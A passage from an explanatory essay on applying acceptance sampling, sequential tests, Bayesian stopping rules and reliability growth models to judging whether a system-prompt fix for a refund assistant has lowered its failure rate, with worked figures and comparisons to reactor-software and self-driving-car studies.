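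Requiring a run with no failures therefore saves tests but rejects one good patch in four. Western Electric, which made the Bell System's equipment, warned its engineers about this in an inspection handbook. The handbook compared four plans that all kept the average share of defective goods reaching customers below 2%. To pass about 98% of the time, a product could have at most 0.1% defective items under the plan (18, 0), 0.5% under (40, 1), 0.9% under (65, 2) and 1.1% under (90, 3).

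Failing a plan does not show that a patch is over the limit. A patch with a true failure rate of 0.5% is well under the 1% limit, yet it fails each of the three plans in the table more often than it passes. To accept such a patch 95% of the time and reject a patch with a 1% rate 95% of the time, the team would need to run about 3,100 tests and allow up to 22 failures.

Some proposals for testing language models specify only part of a test plan. Liang suggests "zero critical safety failures in release suite" as a typical safety gate. This sets the number of allowed failures, c, to zero but leaves the number of tests, n, unspecified, so passing the gate could mean a 5% bound on the failure rate with 59 tests or a 0.1% bound with 2,995.

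### Adding tests when the result disappoints

Dodge's group also devised double sampling, in which an unclear first result leads to a second sample. The refund team could run 350 conversations, accept the patch if none fails and reject it if two or more fail. If exactly one fails, the team runs 164 more and accepts the patch only if all of those pass. This plan accepts a patch with a true failure rate of 1% just under 5% of the time, and rejects a patch with a rate of 0.1% about 9% of the time. Those error rates are nearly as good as the 473-test plan's, but the 0.1% patch needs only about 390 tests on average.

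This works because the team planned the second sample before it started. Suppose it instead plans to run 299 conversations, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 473, where one failure is allowed. Each plan on its own passes a patch with a failure rate at the 1% limit 5% of the time. But the team now accepts a patch that passes either plan, which raises the chance to 7.6%. If it would also continue to 628 after a second failure, the chance is 9.3%. With no limit on the number of extensions, a patch with a failure rate of exactly 1% would be certain to pass eventually.

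Stopping a test early because the results look good also makes a wrong pass more likely. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulates a comparison between an old and a new robot-control program that are equally good. After every 100 trials, up to 1,200, the experimenter applies an ordinary significance test and promotes the new program if the difference is significant. Testing only once would lead to a wrong promotion about 5% of the time, but repeated testing raised the rate to 16.1%.

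An adaptive design lets researchers change how they run an experiment partway through, but only by objective criteria they set in advance. Cook (2022), in *Military Standard 105*, an article on the US military's sampling standard, complains that people take "adaptive" to mean making subjective decisions as a trial goes along.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he set out in a 1947 book, lets the team check the results after every single conversation. For the refund patch it could go like this:

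1. Choose a rate that would be good and a rate that would be bad, here 0.1% and 1%.
2. Start with a score of 1. After each conversation, multiply the score by the probability of that result at the good rate, divided by its probability at the bad rate. A pass multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, which divides it by ten.
3. Accept the patch if the score reaches 20, reject it if the score falls to 1/20, and otherwise test another conversation.

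If the true rate is 1% or more, the score doesn't rise on average, however long the test goes on. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't rise on average can reach 20 in at most one campaign out of 20. The consumer's risk is therefore at most 5% even though the team looks at every result. (Wald's own boundaries for two risks of 5% are 19 and 1/19, which keep to the 5% only approximately.)

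A run without failures reaches the threshold of 20 after 332 conversations, which is 33 more than the fixed plan needs, because the tester is free to check the results along the way. With one failure, the test needs 587 conversations in total. With two, it needs 842, unless both failures occur within the first 179 conversations, in which case the test ends and the patch is rejected. For a patch with a true failure rate of 0.1%, the test takes a little over 400 conversations on average and wrongly rejects the patch about 2% of the time. The fixed plan with a similar risk of wrongful rejection takes 628.

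Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, applies Wald's sequential test to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one calculation, an agent should complete 90% of its tasks, and a fall to 80% counts as a regression. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the regression, a test of fixed size needs about 109 trials. Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test needs an average of 52 trials if the agent is fine and 34 if it has regressed, but the paper's formulas, once a wrong sign is corrected, give about 54 in both cases, which is still half as many as the fixed-size test. In experiments with five models and three kinds of task, Bhardwaj reports a saving of 78%. Savings that large are possible when the true pass rate is far from the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

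Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that are too short to decide. If an agent has to pass 85% of the time and passes 45 tests out of 50, its observed rate is 90%, but the 95% interval extends down to about 79%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive at 90 out of 100. At 180 out of 200, the whole interval is above 85% and the agent passes.

Other methods that allow stopping at any time can require far more conversations than necessary when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose bound meant to hold at every sample size simultaneously. By its formula, a team would need about 32,000 conversations without a failure to show at 95% confidence that p is below 1%. Wald's test needs far fewer because its designer builds in the knowledge that both of the rates to be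 distinguished are small.

### A lot is finished, and use is not

A factory lot contains a fixed number of defective items before anyone inspects it. In a lot of 1,000, a random sample of 258 with no defectives is enough to rule out ten or more defectives in the lot at 95% confidence, since each item that passes leaves one fewer that could be defective. Inspecting all 1,000 would remove any doubt.

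Future conversations do not form a lot in this sense, because they have not happened yet, their number is not fixed, and testing does not use them up. The refund team needs 299 clean tests for its 1% claim whether the company expects 1,000 more billing conversations or ten million, and no number of tests would give it the certainty of a full inspection.

Even in a factory, the lot that inspectors test may differ from the goods that customers receive. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) points out that the plans in ISO 2859-2, an international standard, limit the risk for the whole lot, including the sample. If testing destroys the sample, customers get only the rest of the lot, which can miss the limit even if the whole lot met it. A company's customers get none of the conversations that its team tested, so the team's claim is entirely about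 untested conversations.

Inspectors can also do two things that the team can't. They can sample at random from the items they will ship, while the team has to use past or invented conversations. And when a lot fails, inspectors can check every item and remove the defective ones, which some of the Bell plans relied on to keep up the average quality of what was shipped. The team can't check next month's conversations in advance and remove the bad ones.

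A prompted model is better compared to the machine that makes the items. The formulas for n and c still apply, because they assume a constant failure probability and don't depend on the size of a lot. But if the machine fails inspection, somebody adjusts it, and the items it made earlier are then samples from a different machine.

### Running the same test until it passes

When the patched assistant gives a wrong deadline, a developer will usually edit the prompt and rerun the suite. Littlewood and Wright examined the equivalent decision for the reactor shutdown software.

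The difficulty arose in discussions of what to do if the software failed on a demand during the test. Statistically, a longer run could have made up for one failure. But neither the regulator nor the utility would accept software with a known fault in a reactor, so engineers would have to find the fault, remove it and test the software again. Somebody proposed treating the repaired software as new and repeating the original test. The argument was that this would be conservative, because the software would get no credit for demands it had handled correctly before the failure.

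Littlewood and Wright show that the proposal is not always conservative, because it discards unfavourable evidence as well as favourable evidence. A failure on one of the first few demands is evidence that the developers did poor work or that the problem is hard, and either would make further faults more likely. They also object that software that never improves will eventually pass if people keep testing it.

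In the refund example, even useless edits would pass fairly soon. Suppose that the assistant gives a wrong deadline in exactly 1% of billing conversations, and that none of the developer's edits makes any difference. Each attempt at 299 clean conversations then has a 5% chance of success. If the developer stops at each failure, edits the prompt and starts counting again from zero, getting a clean run takes about 1,900 conversations on average. At a cent per conversation, that costs $19. This calculation assumes new test conversations on every attempt. Rerunning the same ones creates a separate problem, because the edits can come to fit those particular conversations.

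### The Bayesian stopping rule

The rule that Littlewood and Wright propose keeps count of everything. It starts from the uniform prior:

1. Calculate how many demands the software must handle without failure for the probability that p is below 0.001 to reach 99%. The answer is 4,602.
2. Run the test. If all the demands succeed, accept the software.
3. If one fails, stop and remove the fault. Update the distribution for p with all the results so far, including the failure.
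4. Calculate how many further demands must now succeed to bring the probability back to 99%, and test again.

The later a failure occurs, the less further testing the repaired software needs. After a failure on the first demand, it must handle 6,634 more without an error. After a failure on the 1,000th, it must handle 5,635 more. If the failure occurs on the 2,033rd, the next test is as long as the original one, and if it occurs on the 4,602nd, the next test is 2,033 demands long.

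In each case the two numbers add up to 6,635, because the updated distribution depends only on the number of failures and the total number of demands. Anyone can therefore work out the requirements before testing starts. The refund figures below come from the same calculation for a 1% limit at 95%.

| Failures so far | Total demands, reactor software | Total conversations, refund patch |
|---|---|---|
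| 0 | 4,602 | 298 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 472 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 627 |

Littlewood and Wright prove that, with a uniform prior, the total is one less than the classical one for any number of failures.

The paper also works through an example with successive failures. The first failure comes on the 1,200th demand. With one failure, the required total is 6,635 demands, so the next test must contain 6,635 − 1,200 = 5,435. The paper wrongly gives 5,335. If that test fails after another 2,500 demands, the running total is 3,700. With two failures, the required total is 8,402, so the third test must contain 8,402 − 3,700 = 4,702 demands, as in the paper.

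Testers can stop and calculate at the first failure only if the demands come in random order. The reactor's demands were more convenient to run in batches by scenario, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant. A failure early in one batch could not have been treated as an early failure in a random sequence, so the testers would have had to finish all 4,602 demands. If one had failed, they would have needed 2,033 more, and if one of those had failed, another 1,767. The same applies to a team that groups its test conversations by topic.

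### Making every failure count against the software

Littlewood and Wright were not satisfied with this rule, because a late failure still leads to an easier test than the original. They preferred to state the requirement as a forecast, such as an 82% chance that the next 1,000 demands all succeed. After N demands with r failures, the chance that the next m all succeed is

the product of (N + 1 − i) / (N + m + 1 − i), for i from 0 to r.

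With no failures this is the earlier forecast formula, and each failure multiplies it by another factor below 1. To get the forecast back up to where it was, N has to grow by more than the length of the original test. They set the forecast at the level that 4,602 clean demands would just achieve, so that the two rules start out equally strict:

| Failures so far | Total demands if p must be below 0.001 | Total demands if the next 1,000 must succeed |
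|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 19,852 |

Under the forecast rule, software that fails on the last demand of its first test has to handle another 5,079 demands without error. Littlewood and Wright prove that if the forecast covers more than one demand, the test after a failure is longer than the one before it, no matter when the failure occurs.

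The refund team could ask for a forecast of whether its next 100 conversations will contain a wrong deadline. After 298 conversations without a failure, the chance that the next 100 contain none is 75%. With one failure, the team needs 644 conversations in total to get back to 75%, compared with 472 under the rule based on a bound.

The forecast rule suits a reactor better than a refund assistant. A single failure to shut down a reactor could be a disaster, so people want to know the chance of getting through a year without one. A company with 100,000 billing conversations a month expects some wrong deadlines whatever it does, and mostly needs to know how many.

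### When the fix makes things worse

Both rules assume that each repair leaves p unchanged. Littlewood and Wright defend this assumption as cautious in one respect, because it makes no allowance for the removal of a fault. That fault's share of the failure probability is unknown and may have been very small.

They admit that it is not cautious at all in another respect. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the software. Failing to remove the old fault would matter less, and retesting the failed case would probably reveal it. They thought harmful repairs would be hard to model and did not try.

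The gap matters more for a prompt than for ordinary code. A programmer who repairs one branch of a program can often show that the other branches never run the changed code. An edited system prompt is part of the input to every conversation, so the edit can change the reply in any conversation that previously passed. The stopping rule still counts those earlier passes, which assumes that the edit did no harm in any of those conversations.

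A team can drop that assumption and still account for its repeated attempts. It judges each new version only on fresh conversations and divides its 5% risk among the attempts. Half goes to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, so the shares never total more than 5%. The first version then has to get through 368 conversations without a failure, the second 437 and the third 505, with about 69 more for each later attempt. However many attempts the team makes, and however bad some of the edits are, the chance that a version with a failure probability of 1% or more ever passes is at most 5%.

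This rule is stricter than the table of totals when the failure comes late. A patch that fails on its 298th conversation needs 174 more conversations under the Bayesian rule and 437 more under this one. For prompts, the extra tests seem worthwhile because they are cheap and the assumption they replace is doubtful. A developer who expects to go through dozens of versions needs other methods.

### Release gates for language-model systems

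Developers have begun to set pass marks for releasing language-model products, though few of these would satisfy Dodge. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, counts a test case as passed only if it succeeds in all of three to five runs. This catches cases that fail often, but a case that fails one time in ten still has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row. The method also runs the old and new versions on the same cases and checks whether the difference is statistically significant.

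Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, measured both of Dodge's risks for a gate that an Italian consultancy uses. The gate tests assistants that answer questions from a company's documents, using suites of tens to a few hundred cases. It calculates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old one's. In its stricter setting, the gate blocks the release if that probability is at least 80%, and refers the release to a person if the probability is at least 40% but below 80%.

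Zeloni and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons at each suite size, with an old version that passed 86.5% of cases overall. They compared the gate with a naive rule that releases the new version if its observed pass rate is no more than three points below the old one's:

| | 20 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| New version 5 points worse: released by the naive rule | 42% | 29% |
| New version 5 points worse: released by the gate | 33% | 22% |
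| New version no different: held up by the gate | 49% | 24% |
| New version 5 points better: released by the gate | 72% | 99% |

Even with 200 cases, the gate releases more than a fifth of clearly worse versions and holds up about a quarter of unchanged ones. A more lenient setting, which calls in a person only at 50%, released 30% to 44% of the worse versions and at some suite sizes did no better than the naive rule. The two versions in the simulation answered independently, and running both on the same cases with a paired test would probably improve these figures. But the refund patch is meant to change the failure rate by two points, which is much smaller than a five-point drop, and a suite of this size provides little evidence about a change that small.

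*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a sequential rule for accepting edits to system prompts, using small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) on school arithmetic and science questions. In each round, another model proposed one edit. Automated loops like this usually keep any edit that raises the score on a small test set, here 40 problems. PACE instead runs the old and new prompts on the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts a running score at 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new prompt is right, and halves it whenever only the old one is. It keeps the edit if the running score reaches 20, which requires at least eight problems that only the new prompt gets right.

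In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the arithmetic prompt, so that only one edit, removing it, would help a lot. The usual rule kept about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of these brought no improvement on 120 fresh problems. PACE kept only the edit that removed the instruction in all five runs. In another experiment, no edit could help much, and the models' answers varied at random. The usual rule kept 13 to 21 edits per run, 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE kept at most one edit in three runs.

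The 5% guarantee in PACE applies to each edit separately, so some useless edits will still pass in a long series. PACE can also miss real gains. When the planted instruction was milder and removing it was worth 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them on average. Collecting eight wins takes a long time when the fault is rare. If the old refund prompt fails in 2% of conversations and the new one never fails, the team would need about 400 conversations with each.

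The strictest of these gates comes from Scale AI. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 agents that audit patient records. Each agent states how confident it is in each case, and cases where its confidence is below a threshold go to a human reviewer. The calculation assumes the reviewer is right 90% of the time. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on 375 cases, froze it, and tested the combination of agent and reviewer on 375 others. To qualify, the combination needed a 95% lower confidence bound on accuracy of at least 76%. Fifteen agents qualified, one of them only by sending every case to the reviewer. The sixteenth, built on GLM-5.2, scored 76.2% but failed because its lower bound was 72.5%.

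Most of the agents qualified because Chatrath and colleagues had aimed five points above the target when they chose the thresholds. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen this way passed on the new cases. When they aimed at the target itself, only 46% did, because a threshold that just meets the target on one set of cases often does so partly by luck. Their rule for a failed test is stricter than rerunning the suite. Nobody may adjust the threshold using the cases it failed, and any change made after seeing the results requires a new set of cases.

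## What the record of earlier versions adds

A clean run is evidence about the version the team tested. By that point the team usually also has a record of earlier versions and the failures that led to each edit. If failures became rarer from one version to the next, ignoring the trend seems wasteful.

Suppose the refund instruction took five edits to get right. The team tested each version on fresh conversations drawn from real use, and edited the prompt as soon as one of them contained a wrong deadline:

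| Version | Conversations up to the first wrong deadline | Edit made in response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | State the 30-day limit |
| 2 | 30 | Count the days from purchase, not delivery |
| 3 | 60 | Apply the limit to gifts too |
| 4 | 90 | Apply it to replies in other languages |
| 5 | 200 | Do not accept a deadline the customer asserts |
| 6 | none in 300 | |

The tests of version 6 alone give an upper bound of 0.99% on its failure rate. If the edits had made no difference, all 700 conversations would be tests of the same prompt, and their five failures would give a higher bound of 1.5%. The history can support a bound below 0.99% only if the team assumes that the fixes helped. In a reliability growth model, that assumption specifies exactly how much they helped.

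### Three models of repair

Engineers have built such models since the early 1970s, and Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, names Jelinski and Moranda among the pioneers. Their model supposes that a program starts with N faults, that every fault causes failures at the same rate φ, and that each failure leads to the removal of one fault. While version i is running, the failure rate is

λ_i = φ · (N − i + 1).

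In the model, every fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount, and after N fixes the program is perfect. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), a study of outages in machine-learning services, lists the model's other assumptions: failures are independent and equally severe, the software runs in testing as it does in production, and repairs are immediate and introduce no new faults.

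Goel and Okumoto replaced the countdown of faults with a Poisson process, in which the number of failures in any stretch of testing is random around a known average. The expected number of failures by conversation t is

m(t) = a · (1 − e^(−bt)).

Here a is the number of failures the team would expect if it kept testing and fixing forever, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. The failure rate, a · b · e^(−bt), falls smoothly towards zero.

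Both models assume that repairs work. Lecture slides by Tian (2005), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, give Goel and Okumoto's variant for imperfect repair, λ_i = φ · (N − s(i − 1)). The formula only makes sense if s is the probability that a fix succeeds, although the slides label it as the probability that a fix fails. The right-hand side equals φs · (N/s − (i − 1)), which is the Jelinski-Moranda formula with different constants, so the failure rate still falls by an equal step each time. It is therefore impossible to tell from a log of the gaps between failures how many fixes failed.

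Littlewood and Verrall treated repair as uncertain. In their model each version has its own failure rate λ_i, drawn at random from a gamma distribution with shape α and average α/ψ(i), where ψ(i) grows with each fix. The average rate goes down, but any particular fix can push the actual rate up. With α = 1, a fix that doubles ψ halves the average rate, yet there is a one in three chance that the new version is worse than the old one. The chance that version i gets through t conversations without a failure is

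(ψ(i) / (ψ(i) + t))^α.

### What the models predict from the refund log

For Jelinski-Moranda, the team looks for the N and φ that make the log most probable. For a given N, the best φ is the number of failures divided by the total exposure, which counts each conversation once for every fault still present. With N = 5, the exposure is

5·20 + 4·30 + 3·60 + 2·90 + 1·200 = 780,

so φ is 5/780, or 0.64%. The estimated failure rate starts at 3.2% and drops by 0.64 points with each fix, which leaves version 6 with a rate of zero. No other N fits better. In fact N = 5 is already the best fit immediately after the fifth edit, before anyone has tested version 6 at all.

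The same log gives these estimates under the other two models, if ψ(i) grows by an equal amount with each fix:

| Method | Failure probability of version 6 | Wrong deadlines in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda, best estimate | 0% | 0 |
| Goel-Okumoto, best estimate | 0.046% | 46 |
| Littlewood-Verrall, best estimate | 0.41% | about 400 |
| 300 clean tests alone, 95% upper bound | 0.99% | about 1,000 |

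The Goel-Okumoto fit has a = 5.08 and b = 0.006. Under this fit, the expected total number of failures is 5.08, and five have already happened, so almost none remain. In the Littlewood-Verrall fit, the average gap between failures grows by about 46 conversations with each fix and has reached about 247, but failures continue indefinitely.

The log provides little basis for choosing between these models. The observed gaps are almost equally probable under the Goel-Okumoto and Littlewood-Verrall fits, within about 15%, but the two fits' predictions differ by a factor of nine. Jelinski-Moranda fits somewhat better than either, but if we assume one more fault in that model, the log is still about a quarter as probable, and the failure probability of version 6 rises from zero to 0.34%.

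The estimates also change a lot on little evidence. Just after the fifth edit, the Goel-Okumoto estimate of the failure probability was 0.59%. After the 300 clean conversations, it fell to a thirteenth of that, mainly because the model assumes a limited supply of faults, so a long gap between failures implies that few faults remain. That inference fails if the supply is not limited in this way.

### Why the number of fixes says little

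Faults differ in how often they cause failures. In Adams's IBM study, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) point out in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that working out a failure rate from a fault count requires knowing both how many faults remain and how much each contributes. Making 51 logged fixes may therefore improve reliability little more than making one.

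Adams found that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance came from a fairly small number of frequent faults, which were discovered early in a product's life. Allowing for fixes that introduce new errors, he concluded that for most faults found late, a typical customer was better off waiting until the fault caused trouble than installing the fix beforehand. A developer who adds a line to the system prompt for every odd case faces the same trade-off.

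When some faults cause failures more often than others, the faults can seem to be running out when many remain. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) builds on a pattern seen at Siemens, where the failure rates of successive faults form a geometric sequence. Suppose the most common fault in a prompt causes failures in 1.6% of conversations, and each fault after it is half as common as the one before. If the team finds and fixes them in that order, each fix halves the overall failure rate, so the average gap between failures doubles, from about 31 conversations to 62, 125, 250 and 500. After five fixes, the failure probability is 0.1%, but infinitely many faults remain. The Jelinski-Moranda model, fitted to such a log, could easily give an estimate of zero remaining faults.

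### Whether prompt fixes fit the models

A fault in conventional code has a specific location, and its effects repeat. Littlewood and Strigini note that if a program fails on a particular input, including its state and timing, it will always fail on that input until someone fixes the fault. A programmer can therefore rerun the failed case to see whether the repair worked. But a language model may answer the same conversation correctly on the next attempt even if nothing has been fixed. In the original refund example, the model gave a wrong deadline for disputes 28% of the time, so an edit that did nothing would pass a single retest 72% of the time.

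It is also unclear what counts as one fault. The developer could count all wrong deadlines in disputes as a single fault, or count a separate fault for each kind of argument a customer might use. N depends on this choice, even though the assistant is the same either way. Littlewood-Verrall suits prompts better in this respect because it requires only the failure rate of each version.

A fix to a prompt can also introduce new faults. When Askell told Claude not to open with "certainly", it switched to another affirmation. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, analysed 1,262 prompt changes in 243 software repositories and found that changes can introduce logical inconsistencies. This is a problem for a growth model because the latest edit can do harm, and the log holds the least data on that edit. Littlewood and Strigini describe these models as sophisticated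 trend fitting, which will miss a short-term reversal such as a failed fix or a new fault. For this reason the UK nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one whose reliability has to be demonstrated from scratch.

The refund log was also unusually clean, because every conversation came from real use and the team counted them all. Most prompt fixes follow a complaint or a deliberate search for failures. If testers run out of ideas, the gaps between failures lengthen and the model's estimate of reliability rises, even though the prompt hasn't improved. Testers who get better at finding failures can make real improvement look like decline. Often there is no usable log. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that developers had documented only 21.9% of the prompt changes in commit messages, the notes that accompany a change in a repository. Even a complete list of fixes is useless for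 these models without the number of conversations between fixes.

### How well growth models have predicted

For ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini called growth modelling probably one of the most successful techniques available. They wrote that, given suitable data, one can generally get accurate estimates and know that they are accurate. *Good enough reliability models*, a blog post on software engineering research, is more sceptical. It says there is too little data to be confident that any of the many models predicts consistently better than the others, and that nearly all the data comes from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s.

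Both can be right, depending on how long the record is. With a long record, a team can fit a model to the early part, compare its forecasts with what happened next, and discard the model if the forecasts were poor. The team doesn't need to know beforehand which model will do well. With only five failures, though, it has almost no data to check the forecasts against.

*An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) includes a respectable forecast. An old IBM data set records 46 failures over 21 days. A model fitted to the first 14 days, which had 30 failures, predicted 19.1 failures for the last seven. There were 16, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

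But Huynh also shows that a good fit reveals little about the underlying process. Over the first 14 days, the fitted curve of accumulated failures bends upwards, so failures keep speeding up. Extended to 21 days, the same curve starts to flatten halfway through day 15, just after the data it was fitted to runs out. The formula produces the flattening, and the first 14 days do not establish that it was real. Huynh then simulated 200 deliberately difficult histories and used one statistical procedure to infer how many times the true curve changed the direction of its bend. The procedure gave a single number in only 22 cases, and 11 of those were wrong.

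Growth models also need a lot of testing to support a demanding claim. Littlewood and Strigini say that demonstrating an average of x hours between failures can take a test several hundred times as long as x. If the same ratio holds for conversations, demonstrating a rate of one failure in 1,000 could take several hundred thousand of them. Testing only the latest prompt, 2,995 conversations without a failure would support a bound of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the team can run that many new tests, it has little reason to rely on the trend across earlier versions.

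Nobody appears to have published a growth model fitted to the failures and fixes of any language model, including fixes to a system prompt. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) propose treating retraining or a change of policy as a repair and modeling the failures before and after it. They fit data from self-driving cars. The earlier growth models that *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) mentions are also for self-driving cars.

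Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which test cars in California left autonomous mode. They divided the monthly counts by miles driven to get a rate, which a list of incidents alone could not give. The rate fell over time for Cruise and Pony AI and stayed flat for Zoox. Waymo's seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points. But Waymo's counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson process would produce. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, too large to distinguish the decline from no change. A chat assistant's failures could cluster in the same way, for instance when a sale brings many similar refund questions. Pan and colleagues also say that a changed prompt requires retesting the affected parts, since evidence from the earlier configuration may no longer be valid.

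### A new version that is probably no worse

A team may not know how much an edit improved the prompt but still be fairly sure that it did no harm. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much that kind of belief can add to confidence in a new system. They considered cases such as a new reactor protection system replacing an old one in the same plant.

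Their method is conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, but here the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify. The assessor then calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

Suppose the refund patch might affect how often the assistant reveals one customer's details to another. The old prompt handled thousands of conversations without doing so. The calculation has four steps:

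1. State a limit for the old prompt and the doubt about it. Here the team is 99% sure that the old failure probability was at most p_old = 0.1%, so the doubt α is 1%.
2. State the confidence c that the new prompt is no worse than the old one, say 90%.
3. Work out how likely it is that both beliefs are true. The probability is at least c − α, or 89%, and in that case the new prompt is also within 0.1%. Nothing restricts the new prompt in the remaining D = 1 − c + α, or 11%.
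4. Give that 11% whichever failure probability z, above p_old, does the most damage after n clean tests of the new prompt.

The worst-case expected failure probability is the largest value, over all such z, of

[D · z(1 − z)^n + (1 − D) · p_old(1 − p_old)^n] / [D · (1 − z)^n + (1 − D) · (1 − p_old)^n].

A very high z would almost certainly have produced a failure in the tests, and a very low one does little harm, so the worst value lies in between. With no tests at all, the worst case is that the new prompt always fails in the unrestricted 11%, and the expected failure probability is 11.1%. Clean tests bring it down fast:

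| Confidence that the new prompt is no worse | After 10 clean tests | After 300 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.80% | 0.195% | 0.129% |
| 90% | 0.51% | 0.114% | 0.104% |
| 99% | 0.17% | 0.102% | 0.101% |
| 100% | 0.14% | 0.101% | 0.100% |

Littlewood and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 1,000 tests at 90% confidence and above, and the rest are calculated from the formula. With a uniform prior and no history, 300 clean tests give an expected failure probability of 0.33%. The old record helps here, because even with only 50% confidence that the edit did no harm, the worst case after 300 tests is below 0.33%.

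The 50% row uses the figure Littlewood and colleagues suggest for bug fixes. Programmers mean to improve a program and succeed more often than they make it worse, so 50% should be a cautious choice. Littlewood and colleagues say they know of no case in which practitioners have put a number on this belief. The argument rests on experience with code and concerns the behaviour the programmer was trying to fix. An edit about refund deadlines isn't meant to protect customers' privacy, so the team needs separate evidence that it did no harm to privacy.

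### Why the method does not help with the fault itself

No figure in the table is below 0.1%, and no number of clean tests would change that. The team has said only that the old prompt's failure rate was at most 0.1% and that the new prompt's is no higher. Both statements are true if both rates are exactly 0.1%, so the worst-case calculation always includes that possibility.

This floor makes the method useless for the behaviour that the patch targets, because the old prompt's error rate was already high enough to need fixing. The old refund prompt gave a wrong deadline in 2% of conversations. If the team is 90% confident that the patch did not raise that rate, the worst-case expected rate after 300 clean tests is 2.01%. The tests alone support a much stronger claim.

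To get below the floor, the assessor has to believe something more favourable about the old system. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who gives the old system a 50% chance of being perfect, is 99% sure that its failure rate was at most 0.1%, and is 90% confident in the new one. After 10,000 clean tests, the worst-case failure rate is 0.0037%. Giving the old system an even chance of being perfect may be reasonable for a simple protection system whose code engineers have analysed line by line. It is impossible for a behaviour that the old prompt has already shown, and hard to justify for any other behaviour of a language model.

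An assessor may instead have a complete probability distribution for the old system's failure probability and be certain that the new system is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old distribution as the prior for the new system is then too optimistic, though it may seem cautious. In their example, the old system's expected failure probability is 0.1%. After 100,000 clean tests of the new system, this prior gives 0.0009%, while the worst case is 0.0026%, about three times as high.

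The shortcut goes wrong in the cases where the old system was very bad. Under the shortcut, the new system would be just as bad in those cases, so clean tests would soon rule them out. But the new system could be somewhat better than the old one, good enough to pass the tests and still bad enough to matter. The shortcut leaves out this possibility, even though it is consistent with the belief that the new system is no worse than the old one.

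### When the record contains failures

Littlewood and colleagues assumed that the new version passed every test. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the approach to records that include failures. They ask how likely the software is to handle its next m demands correctly. Like Littlewood and Wright, they treat a fix as having changed nothing.

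Littlewood and Wright had used a uniform prior. Salako and Muhammad keep only three facts from that prior, the probabilities it gives to p being below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, and higher still. Within each range, the calculation may put the probability wherever it does the most harm. These are the total demands required for an 82% chance that the next 1,000 succeed:

| Failures so far | Uniform prior | Worst case given the three facts |
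|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 51,882 |
| 1 | 9,681 | 56,634 |
| 2 | 14,766 | 81,955 |
| 3 | 19,852 | 107,674 |

Much of the apparent evidence in the uniform-prior column therefore came from the assumed shape of the prior. The larger numbers of tests are not always necessary, however. A uniform prior gives only a one in 10,000 chance that p is below one in 10,000, and an assessor with good reasons to think such a low p is more likely than that would need fewer tests. At a cent per conversation, the 56,634 tests in the second row cost $566, which many companies could afford.

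After a failure, though, no amount of testing is enough with some prior beliefs. If the refund team wants a 75% chance that its next 100 conversations contain no wrong deadline, it must have given some probability, before testing, to a range of values of p that excludes zero and lies entirely below about 0.29%. If its stated beliefs don't do this, the worst-case forecast never reaches 75%, however many clean conversations follow the failure.

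## How much information a test suite holds

The calculations so far counted 300 test conversations as 300 separate pieces of evidence and assumed the grader judged every one correctly. But writing test conversations takes work, so a team may write a few dozen and run each several times. It may also use another language model as the grader.

Suppose the refund team wrote only 30 scenarios and ran each ten times. The results can vary because some scenarios are harder than others, and because the assistant may get the same scenario right on one run and wrong on the next. Repeating each scenario measures only the second kind of variation. If the assistant passes an easy scenario ten times, the team learns almost nothing about how it would handle a harder one that nobody wrote.

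### What repeated sampling has found

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words). A grading model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got replies with different labels.

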